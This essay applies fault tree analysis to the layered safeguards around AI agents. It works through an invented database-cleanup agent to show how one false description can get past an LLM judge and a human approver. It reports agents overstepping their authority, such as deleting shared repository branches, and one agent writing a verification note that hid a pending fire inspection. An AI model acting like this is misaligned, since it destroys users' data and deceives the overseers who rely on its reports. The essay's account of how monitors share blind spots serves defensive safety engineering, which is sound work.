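# Fault Tree Methods for Finding Single Points of Failure in Layered AI Agent Safeguards

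## Agent safeguards and the basic ideas of fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how a system can fail. An analyst picks one harmful outcome, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause until the remaining faults are simple enough not to break down further. The finished diagram shows which combinations of those faults are enough to cause the outcome. Engineers developed the method for missiles and later used it on aircraft, nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Developers of AI agents usually surround an agent with several safeguards (a safeguard is any measure for preventing or limiting harm from the agent's actions) and call the deployment safe because all of them would have to fail at once to allow a disaster. Fault tree analysis can test this claim by checking whether a single fault could defeat every safeguard.

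### The usual safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that can operate other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies, distinguishes agents by their ability to reason, plan and act without human intervention. The functions that an agent can call are its tools, which might run shell commands, edit files or query databases. An agent can act on its own wrong conclusion, for example by deleting a database table, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from an internal log involving the company's coding agent. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, it attempted to restructure a production database, the live database that a business runs on.

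Six safeguards are common: an instruction to ask first, permission rules, an LLM judge, human approval, limited credentials and backups.

The agent's own prompt includes an instruction to stop and check with someone before doing anything destructive. This safeguard works only when the agent recognises that an action is destructive.

Permission rules are ordinary code outside the model. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software harness for running agents in which a function allows each proposed tool call, denies it, or prompts the user. The rules include fixed safety checks, restrictions for a particular run, and each tool's defaults. A stricter variant removes the dangerous tool from the agent's list, so the agent cannot call it.

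An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the agent's proposed action and allows, blocks or escalates it. The judge in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it cannot sway the judge towards a bad decision. The judge still allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

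Human approval may be the weakest safeguard on the list in routine use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The LLM judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

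Credentials are the passwords and keys an agent uses. An agent whose key permits only reading cannot delete anything, regardless of its reasoning. ASD (2026) recommends limiting permissions to the minimum needed for approved tasks, requiring human approval for high-impact actions, and monitoring continuously. Backups are the last safeguard and apply after the action, when they can make a deletion reversible.

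A list of these six safeguards can overstate how many of them examine any particular action. In Claude Code, the permission rules run before the judge, so an action covered by a narrow "allow" rule never reaches the judge. The judge also largely replaces human approval. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on several plans, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey that also examines five commercial agents, finds a similar pattern, in which model-based checks are the only alternative to constant permission requests.

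### The multiplication argument

The case for using several safeguards together rests on a short calculation. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions, an illustrative figure. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would bring it down to one in ten thousand. The appeal is obvious, since nobody has to build a very good safeguard, only several mediocre ones. Builders do reason this way. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design that combines hidden tools, an approval system, a check for conflicting edits and snapshots of the file system, and calls these "deliberately independent; a bug in one does not weaken another."

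Independence here has an exact meaning. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Without that assumption, the share that passes all three safeguards is

P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

The second and third factors may be higher than 10%, because the harmful actions that the first safeguard misses are disproportionately ones that look harmless, and they may well look harmless to the next safeguard too. If the second safeguard misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what is left, then all three miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4% of harmful actions. That is forty times the original answer, although each safeguard could still miss only 10% of harmful actions overall. At the extreme, the three miss exactly the same actions, so the joint figure is 10% and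 two of the safeguards add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this point about techniques for aligning AI systems, arguing that redundant protection helps only to the extent that the techniques do not share failure modes.

So separate code is not enough to make safeguards independent. It may keep a bug in the approval system from affecting the snapshots, but multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities also requires that no single misleading fact can get an action past several bug-free safeguards, which separate engineering cannot guarantee.

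Multiplying failure probabilities can give the wrong answer even when components fail independently. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, give a hardware example with two amplifiers in parallel. Either can do the job alone, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, so multiplying gives a one in a million chance of losing both. But in only 90% of failures does the circuit go open and the other amplifier keep working. In 5% the amplifier shorts, which brings down the whole system. They conservatively treat the remaining 5%, a mixture of other faults, as equally serious. Each amplifier therefore has a one in ten thousand chance of causing system failure by itself, and the pair has a two in ten thousand chance. This is 200 times the multiplied figure, which accounts only for failures that a second amplifier can cover.

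Vesely and colleagues sharply criticize the tiny probabilities, such as 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻¹⁸, that careless multiplication produces. In their view, a number like that means only that the system will fail far more often than calculated, in some way the analyst did not consider.

### Where the method comes from

Fault tree analysis was first developed for a system that was too dangerous to study by letting it fail. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs with devising it around 1961 (Boeing says 1962) to evaluate the launch control system of Minuteman, the US Air Force's intercontinental missile. Boeing then applied it to the entire missile. The first technical papers were presented at a Seattle conference in 1965, and Boeing began using the method in commercial aircraft design soon afterwards. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues,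 2002) reports that the Minuteman analysis needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

Nuclear engineers took up fault tree analysis in the 1970s. *Fault trees*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, credits the reactor safety study known as WASH-1400 with formalising the method as part of risk assessment. From 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission taught a course on it to more than 200 staff and contractors, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 grew out of that course.

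NASA came to fault tree analysis less directly. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The result put NASA off numerical risk analysis until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the meantime the agency relied on qualitative methods, chiefly failure mode and effects analysis, in which the analyst supposes that each component fails in a particular way and traces the consequences forward. With a fault tree, the analyst instead works backward from one harmful outcome to every combination of faults that could produce it.

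### The terms, on a tree with three faults

Vesely and colleagues teach the vocabulary of fault tree analysis with a small water system. Two pumps draw from the same source, either pump is enough on its own, and the water reaches a reactor through a single valve.

The top event is the harmful outcome that a fault tree explains, here "no water flows to the reactor". A different outcome, such as flooding, would need its own tree. Basic events are the faults at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further. This tree has three: pump 1 fails to run (A), pump 2 fails to run (B), and the valve fails closed (C). The analyst chooses how far to break down the faults and what to leave out. This example ignores the pipes, so a burst pipe could stop the water without appearing in the tree.

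Gates connect the events. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate's output occurs if any input does.

```
No water flows to the reactor   (top event)
└── OR
    ├── C: the valve fails closed
    └── AND
        ├── A: pump 1 fails to run
        └── B: pump 2 fails to run
```

In fault tree notation, a plus sign means "or" and a dot means "and", so the same tree is T = C + A·B.

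A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. This tree has five: {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Three of them include events that aren't needed. In {A, C}, for instance, the closed valve stops the water whether or not pump 1 works. A cut set is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event, so only {C} and {A, B} are minimal. The order of a minimal cut set is the number of events in it, so {C} has order one and {A, B} has order two. A basic event that forms a minimal cut set by itself is a single point of failure. In this system, that event is the closed valve.

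Path sets describe the same tree in terms of prevention. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose prevention guarantees that the top event does not occur. This tree has two, {A, C} and {B, C}, because water flows as long as the valve stays open and one pump runs. Both contain C, which is a single point of failure. In any fault tree, every minimal path set contains all the single points of failure, because each of them can cause the top event by itself.

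A house event is a condition that the analyst fixes as true or false. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, recommend house events for representing operating modes, design options and equipment that is out for maintenance. Suppose that pump 2 is in the workshop. The analyst replaces B with a house event set to true, and the tree shrinks to T = C + A. Pump 1, previously half of a redundant pair, is now a single point of failure, although nothing has broken. Turning off human approval in an agent's settings has the same kind of effect.

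Some made-up probabilities show why order matters. If each of the three faults has a probability of one in a thousand and they are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million, and the top event has a probability of about 0.001001. The valve accounts for almost all of that. A third pump would lower the total only negligibly, to about 0.001000. Adding safeguards to a part of a system that already has several can help just as little.

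The single point of failure is easy to spot in the diagram above, where the valve is a direct input to an OR gate, but it is much harder to see when the same logic takes another form. Vesely and colleagues start from a different tree, with an AND gate at the top. One input to that gate occurs if A, B or C occurs, and the other occurs if C occurs or if A and B both do. C alone causes the top event because it produces both inputs, even though the AND gate seems to require two separate failures. A few lines of algebra reduce this tree to C + A·B, which gives the same two minimal cut sets as before.

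One mistake can get through five safeguards, even when the fault tree seems to require five faults because it shows the deployment as an AND gate with one input for the failure of each safeguard. Suppose the agent mistakes a shared database for a disposable test copy, a kind of error that Anthropic lists among the reasons for dangerous actions. The agent sees no reason to ask before acting. If it does ask, its request describes a routine clean-up of test data, and the reviewer approves it. The same misjudgment, meaning a wrong belief or classification on which later decisions rest, is now beneath two of the five inputs. If it is enough by itself to cause all five failures, it is a minimal cut set of order one.

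## Building a fault tree for an agent deployment

Most of the work is in building the tree, because whether one mistaken belief can defeat every safeguard depends on details such as what the reviewer can read and which key the agent holds. If the analyst leaves those details out, the result will look reassuring no matter how carefully a computer solves the tree.

The worked example is an invented deployment called the database agent. A company uses an agent to maintain its databases. The work includes deleting test copies that developers no longer use, so the permission rules allow the delete command. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to stop and ask before touching anything in production. An LLM judge examines each proposed deletion, an employee then approves or refuses it, and the company keeps backups.

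### Wording the top event

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide a fault tree analysis into eight steps. The first five, completed before anyone draws a gate, set the objective, the top event, the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules. They report a surprising number of cases in which the analyst got the top event wrong without checking it with the person who needed the answer. They advise writing down what success means and then negating it. If a cooling system succeeds when two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, it fails when at least two pumps fail to start or to run that long.

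For the database agent, success means that every production database is intact or restorable after each maintenance run. The top event is therefore that the agent deletes production data and the company cannot recover it. This wording leaves open whether "cannot recover" means never or, for example, not within a day. Without the clause about recovery, the backups would have no place in the tree.

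The wording of the top event can be too broad or too narrow. "The agent causes harm" would put leaked passwords and wrong invoices in the same tree, and Vesely and colleagues warn that an overly general top event makes an analysis unmanageable. "The agent deletes the orders table during Sunday's clean-up" would leave out the deletion of any other table.

The top event also determines which gates the tree contains. Stamatelatos and colleagues show this with two valves in a row between a source and a receiver. If the top event is "no flow", one blocked valve is enough, so the tree has OR gates. If it is "inadvertent flow", the source must release something and both valves must let it pass, so the tree has AND gates. Similarly, a destructive command gets through only if all of the database agent's safeguards let it pass, but a single safeguard can block a command that the company needs. Each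 extra safeguard therefore adds an input to the AND gate in the deletion tree and a new cause of failure in a tree for blocked maintenance. An analyst who draws only the deletion tree will miss that new cause of failure.

### Setting the boundary and the level of detail

Vesely and colleagues use a telephone to illustrate how to set a system's boundary. Someone who can't hear the bell from another room need only consider the telephone, while someone investigating static has to include the lines outside the house. For the database agent, the boundary should include anything that could give a safeguard false information: the agent, its prompt and tools, the inventory that lists the company's servers, the judge, the approver, the credentials and the backups. This tree leaves out fires, intruders and employees who delete data by hand.

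A boundary around the language model alone would be too narrow. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, observe that failures in these systems often come from interactions between models, memory stores, external services and user interfaces, and that these interactions can hide the root cause. If the analyst leaves something out, Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend showing it on the tree with its assumed state so that someone can develop it later. They also describe a fault tree as a snapshot of one configuration at one time, so a new model version or a changed approval setting is a reason to review the tree.

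In the experience of Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts building fault trees include too much detail more often than too little. A valve has over a hundred parts, and a reader would struggle to recognise it in a tree that listed them all. Their rule is to go deep enough to expose dependencies, and otherwise no deeper than the data and the purpose justify. By this rule, a fault tree for a language model should not go down to individual weights. "The agent believes that this server is a test system" is about the right level, because an engineer can check the belief against the facts and later decisions depend on it.

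Stopping a fault tree one level too high can hide a shared dependency. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky actions. In its small example, two reviewers must both approve an action. Each gets its facts from a different software interface, but both interfaces draw on the same database, so corrupting that database is enough to defeat the safeguard. A tree that stopped at the interfaces would miss this and show that both interfaces had to fail.

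### Asking for the immediate cause

The analyst works down from the top event in the smallest possible steps, at each one identifying the direct causes that are necessary and sufficient for the event. Vesely and colleagues call this the "Think Small" rule. Suppose device D passes a signal to E, and no signal arrives at E. The immediate cause is that D has no output. An analyst who jumps straight to "D has no input" will miss the case in which D receives a signal and fails to pass it on.

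In the database agent's tree, the top event has two immediate causes, both necessary: a delete command runs on a production server, and the backups do not restore the data. The command runs because the agent issues it and nothing stops it. Starting with "the agent was confused" would skip every safeguard between the confusion and the deletion, even if the agent does turn out to have been confused.

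The analyst should describe exactly what goes wrong in each event and when, even if the description is long. For example, the analyst should write "the judge allows a delete command addressed to a production server" rather than "judge fails," which is too vague to show what to look for. The analyst should also define all the inputs to a gate before developing any of them further.

The No Miracles rule is especially useful for agents. If a component's normal behaviour would let a fault pass, the analyst must assume the component behaves normally. A network connection that happens to drop just before the deletion doesn't count as protection. Neither does an approver's hunch, if the approver normally approves routine clean-ups.

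### Primary, secondary and command faults

When a fault belongs to a single component, Vesely and colleagues put an OR gate beneath it and look for three kinds of cause. A primary fault occurs under conditions the component was built for, as when a pressure tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld. A secondary fault occurs under conditions beyond the design, as when the tank bursts above that pressure. In a command fault, the component does what it was built to do but acts on a wrong input or signal. In their example, a drawbridge's mechanism works perfectly, but the bridge suddenly rises because the attendant gave the command at the wrong moment.

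All three can happen to the database agent's human approver:

- **Primary:** the request reads "delete the production orders database", the rules forbid this, and the approver approves it anyway.
- **Secondary:** the approver lets the same request through at the end of a shift with several hundred requests, far more than the company designed the job for.
- **Command:** the request reads "delete an unused test copy", the approver correctly finds that the rules allow this, and the approval destroys the production database.

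In the last case the approver has not malfunctioned. It would pass a competence test that used accurately described requests, and a more careful person following the same rules would give the same answer. The same is true of an LLM judge. He and Yu likewise distinguish following the protocol from being right, since a reviewer that obeys every rule can still reach an invalid judgment from a false premise.

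Command faults matter most here because their causes lie upstream, where one source may feed several safeguards. The judge and the approver might have different weaknesses and still receive the same false description. Analysts can easily overlook such faults. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that many fault trees have omitted one or more of the three kinds because of shortcut thinking, and they suggest using the categories as a checklist.

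The line between a primary and a command fault is less clear for people and language models than for pressure tanks, which have a rated pressure. If the company's rules require the approver to look up each server in the inventory, then approving without looking is a primary fault. If the rules merely permit deleting test copies, the same approval is a command fault. The analyst should therefore write down what each safeguard has to verify for itself. The database agent's judge and approver don't have to verify anything, and both rely on the agent's description of the target.

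### The first version of the tree

With each safeguard's miss as a single event, the tree looks like this:

```
The agent deletes production data, and the company
cannot recover them   (top event)
└── AND
    ├── w: the agent proposes a destructive command
    │      against production
    ├── s: the agent's self-check does not stop it
    ├── j: the judge allows it
    ├── h: the human approver approves it
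    └── b: the backups do not restore the data
```

In the notation introduced earlier, T = w·s·j·h·b. Building the tree step by step would give a chain of smaller AND gates, which merge into a single AND gate without changing the logic. The only minimal cut set contains five events, so a disaster seems to require all five faults.

The tree correctly shows that all five events have to occur, but it is a mistake to treat them as basic events and stop there. As Vesely and colleagues put it, an AND gate "implies nothing whatsoever about the antecedents of the input faults." The tree would look the same whether the five events had five causes or one.

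### The dependency table

To find out which it is, the analyst can make a table of what each part of the deployment relies on. The table for the database agent might look like this:

| Part | What it reads | Who wrote that input | Model that runs it | Credential | Who configured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Clean-up task; server inventory | Developers; platform team | Model A | Maintenance key | Platform team |
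| Self-check | The agent's view of the target | The agent | Model A | None | Platform team |
| LLM judge | The command and the agent's description of the target | The agent | Model B | None | Security team |
| Human approver | The agent's summary of the request | The agent | None | Personal approval account | Security team |
| Backups | A schedule that covers every server | Platform team | None | Backup key, but the maintenance key can also delete backups | Platform team |

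The analyst reads down each column and looks for repeated entries. In the column for who wrote the input, the agent appears three times. Let M be the event that the agent mistakes production for a test system. M causes the destructive command, because the agent's task is to delete test copies, and it also keeps the self-check from catching the error. The agent then gives the judge and the approver a false description, and both decide correctly based on that description.

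The credential column also has a repeat, because the agent's maintenance key can delete both the databases and their backups. In this design, the backups are snapshots attached to each database, and deleting a database also deletes its snapshots if the key permits it. The key's permission to delete backups is a fixed feature of the deployment rather than a failure, so it enters the tree as a house event, K, set to true.

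Repeats in the other columns are worth investigating. The self-check runs on the same model as the agent, and the platform team configured three of the five parts. M reaches the judge through its input even though the judge runs on a different model, so using a different model doesn't guarantee independence. Anthropic's practice of hiding the agent's commentary from the judge would remove some false reassurance here, but it would not help the judge identify which server is which.

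He and Yu formalise this kind of table. They map each possible fault to the reviewers it can reach, then count the fewest faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If any three of five reviewers can authorise it and one outdated monitoring feed reaches three of them, the count is one. Using three different models doesn't raise the count if all three read that feed, and adding reviewers doesn't raise it as long as three approvals are still enough.

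These results follow from the definitions, so they don't show how often real reviewers fail together. The result about adding reviewers applies only partly to the database agent's chain, because each new safeguard there has a veto. A sixth safeguard could therefore help, but only if M does not reach it.

### The second version of the tree

The redrawn tree puts M beneath every branch that it reaches. The events with a subscript zero cover each part's other causes of failure.

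```
The agent deletes production data, and the company
cannot recover them   (top event)
└── AND
    ├── w: the agent proposes a destructive command
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── M: the agent mistakes production for
    │       │      a test system
    │       └── w₀: the agent knows that the target is
    │               production and proposes it anyway
    ├── s: the self-check does not stop it
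    │   └── OR
    │       ├── M
    │       └── s₀: the agent recognises production
    │               but does not stop to ask
    ├── j: the judge allows it
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── M
    │       └── j₀: the judge allows a correctly
    │               described deletion
    ├── h: the human approver approves it
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── M
    │       └── h₀: the approver approves a correctly
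    │               described deletion
    └── b: the backups do not restore the data
        └── OR
            ├── K: the agent's credential can delete
            │      the backups   (house event: true)
            └── b₀: the backups are missing or unreadable
```

The formula for this tree is T = (M + w₀)·(M + s₀)·(M + j₀)·(M + h₀)·(K + b₀). K already satisfies the last bracket and M satisfies the other four, so M is a single point of failure, as the algebra for minimal cut sets will confirm. This tree has the same safeguards as the first and differs only in its explanation of why they fail.

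M must have the same name in all four places. If one engineer writes "the judge receives a misleading description" and another writes "the approver is unaware of the target's status", a computer will treat these as separate faults and report a redundancy that doesn't exist. Stamatelatos and colleagues include the naming scheme in the ground rules, which engineers should settle before they draw the tree.

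Putting M directly beneath the OR gates also makes the strong assumption that the false description always gets past the judge and the approver. He and Yu distinguish exposure from failure, since a fault that can reach a reviewer may not mislead it. For example, the approver might recognise the database's name. Vesely and colleagues provide an INHIBIT gate for such cases, which requires both the fault and a stated condition, such as "the approver does not recognise the name". The analyst can also record how often the condition holds.

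The pessimistic version is better for a first search. The approver's instructions don't require recognising names, and the No Miracles rule forbids counting on luck. If the company later gives the approver a dependable way to identify production databases, the failure of that check becomes a separate event in the tree.

### Where basic events come from

M was easy to think of because the example was built around it. For a real deployment, analysts can draw on published classifications of agent faults and on incident reports.

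*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has the classification that best fits a fault tree, although the paper's purpose is to train models that monitor agents. It separates the source of a risk, the agent's resulting misbehaviour, and the harm that follows. Harms can suggest top events, misbehaviours intermediate events, and sources basic events. Its eight sources include outdated or misleading information in the agent's surroundings, corrupted tool output, and the model's own flawed reasoning. The paper criticises older lists for treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives, when the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. A fault tree that placed both side by side under an OR gate would contain the same error.

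*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed list of faults in the surrounding software. The researchers sampled 385 faults from 13,602 bug reports and code fixes in 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in external software that a project depends on (21.9%). Some of the smaller findings, such as login tokens that fail to renew and wrong times caused by faulty date conversion, could go straight into a fault tree.

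Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 developers, and 83.8% said that the list covered the faults they had met. But respondents also pointed to gaps, including failures of meaning and of coordination between agents. The sampling method probably explains some of these gaps. The researchers collected problems that somebody had closed or fixed in the code, and an agent's false belief about what a database is for is unlikely to end up as a code fix. The list is therefore more useful for b₀ than for M.

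In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closer to covering misjudgments. They ran agents based on 12 language models through 1,072 simulated tasks, with another model playing a user who pressed the agent to continue. They then looked for the earliest unsafe decision in each of 170 episodes that an LLM evaluator had labelled unsafe. Four causes accounted for 143 of the 170 (84%): weak reasoning about authority (48), giving in to pressure (40), misreading the context (29) and weak reasoning about consequences (26).

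One example shows how a misread context can lead to a command fault later. An agent had to review a building permit whose summary listed every inspection as passed. The agent looked up the original records, which showed that a fire-safety inspection was still pending, but then wrote a verification note reporting no blocking discrepancy. It closed the permit two turns after seeing the records. A supervisor who read only the note would have had no reason to object.

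An analyst can trace each of the four causes through the dependency table. Misreading the context gives M. Weak reasoning about authority affects fewer safeguards. An agent that knows the target is production, but wrongly believes it has permission, will propose the deletion and skip the self-check, but its description will still name production. The judge and the approver can then catch the error if they check the permission themselves. A full tree would show this misjudgment beneath both w and s. Pressure from a user might also affect the judge if the judge reads the same messages. If the agent reasons poorly about consequences, its description may be accurate but omit what makes the action dangerous.

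The counts are more useful for listing candidate failures than for estimating how often they occur. Every episode included a simulated user applying pressure, which presumably increased the number of failures from pressure, and some of the models date from 2024. The labels are uncertain too. In one episode, an agent was supposed to list old files for review, but it deleted a batch of them after the user told it to remove them directly and skip item-by-item confirmation. The evaluator called this unsafe because the task's rules required explicit confirmation, but a reasonable person could say that the user had authorised it. Pairs of people who labelled 160 other episodes agreed with each other on 80% of them, and individual labels matched the evaluator's 78% of the time.

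### When the analyst cannot list every misjudgment

Nobody can list every false belief a language model might form. Vesely and colleagues did not expect a complete list even for hardware. Their trees cover only the faults the analyst considers credible, and a diamond marks any event the analyst leaves undeveloped because it matters little or information is lacking.

The diamond seems a natural symbol for "some other misjudgment by the agent", but it is hard to know where to put it. If the first four branches share one diamond, the unknown misjudgment becomes a single point of failure whenever K is true, regardless of what the judge and the approver read. Using four separate diamonds means assuming that no unknown misjudgment ever reaches two safeguards, which is the assumption the tree should be used to test.

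The dependency table suggests a solution, which is to define the event by the input it corrupts. The event "the agent's description makes a destructive command look harmless" covers mistaking production for a test system, an empty database or a duplicate, along with mistakes nobody has thought of yet. It goes beneath only the safeguards that rely on the description. The tree then includes unforeseen misjudgments, provided they act through an input listed in the table. However, it is harder to assign a probability to such a broad event, and the event gives engineers less guidance on which mistake to prevent.

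Working forward can uncover inputs that the table has missed. The analyst supposes that one item of information is false, traces it to everything that uses it, and repeats this for each item. For instance, if the agent and the backup schedule relied on the same server inventory, an entry that wrongly marked production as a test system could mislead the agent and leave the database without backups. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend forward analysis as a check on a finished tree, but warn against building a tree from its results, because forward analysis doesn't show how the causes relate to one another.

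He and Yu prove that discovering another shared cause can lower, but never raise, the number of faults needed to reach a decisive group of reviewers. So if M is a single point of failure in a tree with ten misjudgments, it will remain one after the analyst adds ninety more, unless closer study shows that one of the safeguards can detect it. If an incomplete tree has no single point of failure, the next misjudgment the analyst adds could still reach every branch.

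## Computing minimal cut sets

The second tree for the database agent has only ten inputs at the bottom, and M is easy to notice because it fills four of them. Repeated faults are harder to spot in a tree with hundreds of faults, so analysts write the tree as a formula and simplify it, using the same steps for a tree of any size.

### Reducing the formula

The algebra of fault trees resembles school algebra, except that each letter stands for an event that either occurs or does not. Three rules from the table in Vesely and colleagues do nearly all the work:

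| Rule | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | X·(Y + Z) = X·Y + X·Z | "X, and either Y or Z" is the same as "X and Y, or X and Z" |
| Idempotence | X·X = X | An event that appears in two branches is still one event |
| Absorption | X + X·Y = X | If X is enough alone, X together with Y is not a further way to fail |

The formula for the second tree was T = (M + w₀)·(M + s₀)·(M + j₀)·(M + h₀)·(K + b₀). The first two brackets cover the agent's proposal and its self-check:

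```
(M + w₀)·(M + s₀)
  = M·M + M·s₀ + w₀·M + w₀·s₀     (distribution)
  = M + M·s₀ + M·w₀ + w₀·s₀       (idempotence)
  = M + w₀·s₀                     (absorption, twice)
```

In words, a destructive command gets past the agent's own check either because the agent mistakes production for a test system, or because it knows what the target is and still doesn't ask. The judge and the approver come in the same way:

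```
(M + w₀·s₀)·(M + j₀)       = M + w₀·s₀·j₀
(M + w₀·s₀·j₀)·(M + h₀)    = M + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀
```

The last bracket does not contain M, so it needs only distribution:

```
T = (M + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀)·(K + b₀)
  = M·K + M·b₀ + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀·K + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀·b₀
```

There are four minimal cut sets: {M, K}, {M, b₀}, {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀, K} and {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀, b₀}. None has order one. But K, the credential's power to delete backups, is a house event set to true, so the bracket K + b₀ always holds and drops out. That leaves

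T = M + w₀·s₀·j₀·h₀,

with the minimal cut sets {M} and {w₀, s₀, j₀, h₀}. M is a single point of failure. An analyst who entered K as an ordinary basic event would report that every disaster takes at least two faults, when one of the two is there every day.

Vesely and colleagues advise designers to place AND gates as close to the top of the tree as possible to eliminate single-event cut sets. The database agent's tree follows this advice but still has one, because the branches below its AND gate share M.

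### One event, one name

If engineers give M a different name in each of the four branches, the algebra treats it as four events. With the names M₁ to M₄, and K true, the formula becomes

T = (M₁ + w₀)·(M₂ + s₀)·(M₃ + j₀)·(M₄ + h₀).

No letter repeats, so idempotence and absorption remove no terms. Taking one event from each bracket gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 minimal cut sets, all of order four. These cut sets imply that the deployment has no single point of failure, which is wrong even though the algebra is correct.

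The error in the probability is just as large. If every event has an illustrative probability of 1% and the events are independent, the tree with four names gives about 1.6 in ten million. The tree with one name gives 1%, more than 60,000 times as high. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of over 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga show the smallest case of the problem with an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The gate's output also has probability 0.1, but treating the inputs as independent gives 0.01.

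The opposite mistake, giving two different faults the same name, produces a false single point of failure. This is safer, because someone will presumably investigate the reported failure point and find the two faults.

### Top-down substitution

Computers have done this reduction since the 1970s. The best-known algorithm is MOCUS, which Fussell and Vesely proposed in 1972 and which, according to Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, became the core of many fault tree programs. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, presents it as operations on a table in which every row is a possible cut set:

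1. Write the top event in a single row.
2. Pick any gate in the table and replace it with its inputs. For an AND gate, put all the inputs in the same row. For an OR gate, make one copy of the row for each input.
3. Repeat until only basic events remain.
4. Strike out repeats within each row, then delete every row that contains all the events of another row.

For the database agent with K true, the first replacements look like this:

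```
Start:              w, s, j, h

Replace w:          M,  s, j, h
                    w₀, s, j, h

Replace s:          M,  M,  j, h
                    M,  s₀, j, h
                    w₀, M,  j, h
                    w₀, s₀, j, h
```

Replacing j and h as well brings the table to 16 rows, 15 of which contain M. The row "M, M, M, M" simplifies to "M", which makes the other 14 redundant. A program can also simplify rows and remove redundant ones after every replacement. The row "M, j, h" already makes the two rows below it redundant, and removing such rows early keeps the table to at most four rows. NTNU's *Solution exercise 5*, a worked answer from a Norwegian university course, shows the same kind of reduction, with one event in two branches and ten rows reduced to six.

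Substitution can also run from the bottom up. Vesely and colleagues warn that this takes more work, but it produces the minimal cut sets of every gate. The security team, which configured the database agent's judge, could then see that the judge's branch has two minimal cut sets, {M} and {j₀}, and that improving the judge's reasoning affects only {j₀}.

### How the list grows

The number of minimal cut sets can increase exponentially with the size of the tree. Suppose a deployment has five safeguards, each of which can fail in ten ways that no other safeguard shares. The tree has only 50 basic events, but any choice of one fault per safeguard is a minimal cut set, so there are 10⁵ = 100,000 of them. With ten such safeguards, there would be ten billion. Voting has a similar effect. If a harmful action passes when any 10 of 20 reviewers are wrong, those 10 can be chosen in 184,756 ways. Ruijters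 and Stoelinga reject a published claim that an algorithm can find all minimal cut sets in time proportional to the number of basic events, because the list of sets can be exponentially long.

The usual remedy is to keep only the small cut sets, on the grounds that many faults rarely coincide. Vesely and colleagues' analysis of a pressure tank supports this. The tree has two minimal cut sets of order one (a relay and the tank itself) and three of order two. With their sample probabilities, the relay accounts for 86% of the risk and the tank for 14%, while the larger sets contribute less than 0.1%. An algorithm can't find a fault that is missing from the tree, and students who drew this one often left out the relay by going straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. Keeping only the small sets is also less safe when faults are not independent, because four faults occurring together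 is not rare if they share a cause missing from the tree.

An analyst can find single points of failure without listing the minimal cut sets. The analyst leaves the house events as they are, sets one basic event to true and all the others to false, and works through the gates to see whether the top event occurs. A tree with fifty basic events takes fifty checks, and testing every pair takes another 1,225. These checks are enough because a standard tree has no NOT gates, so an extra fault can never undo a failure.

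### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores the whole formula without listing the sets. It consists of yes-or-no questions, one event at a time, and every route through the questions ends in "top event" or "no top event". For the database agent, with K true:

```
M?
├── yes: top event
└── no: w₀?
    ├── no: no top event
    └── yes: s₀?
        ├── no: no top event
        └── yes: j₀?
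            ├── no: no top event
            └── yes: h₀?
                ├── no: no top event
                └── yes: top event
```

Five questions cover all 32 combinations of the five events. The saving is much greater in the deployment with five safeguards, each with ten separate faults, where 50 questions replace 100,000 minimal cut sets. Once any fault of the first safeguard has occurred, it doesn't matter which one, so all ten routes lead to the same question about the second safeguard.

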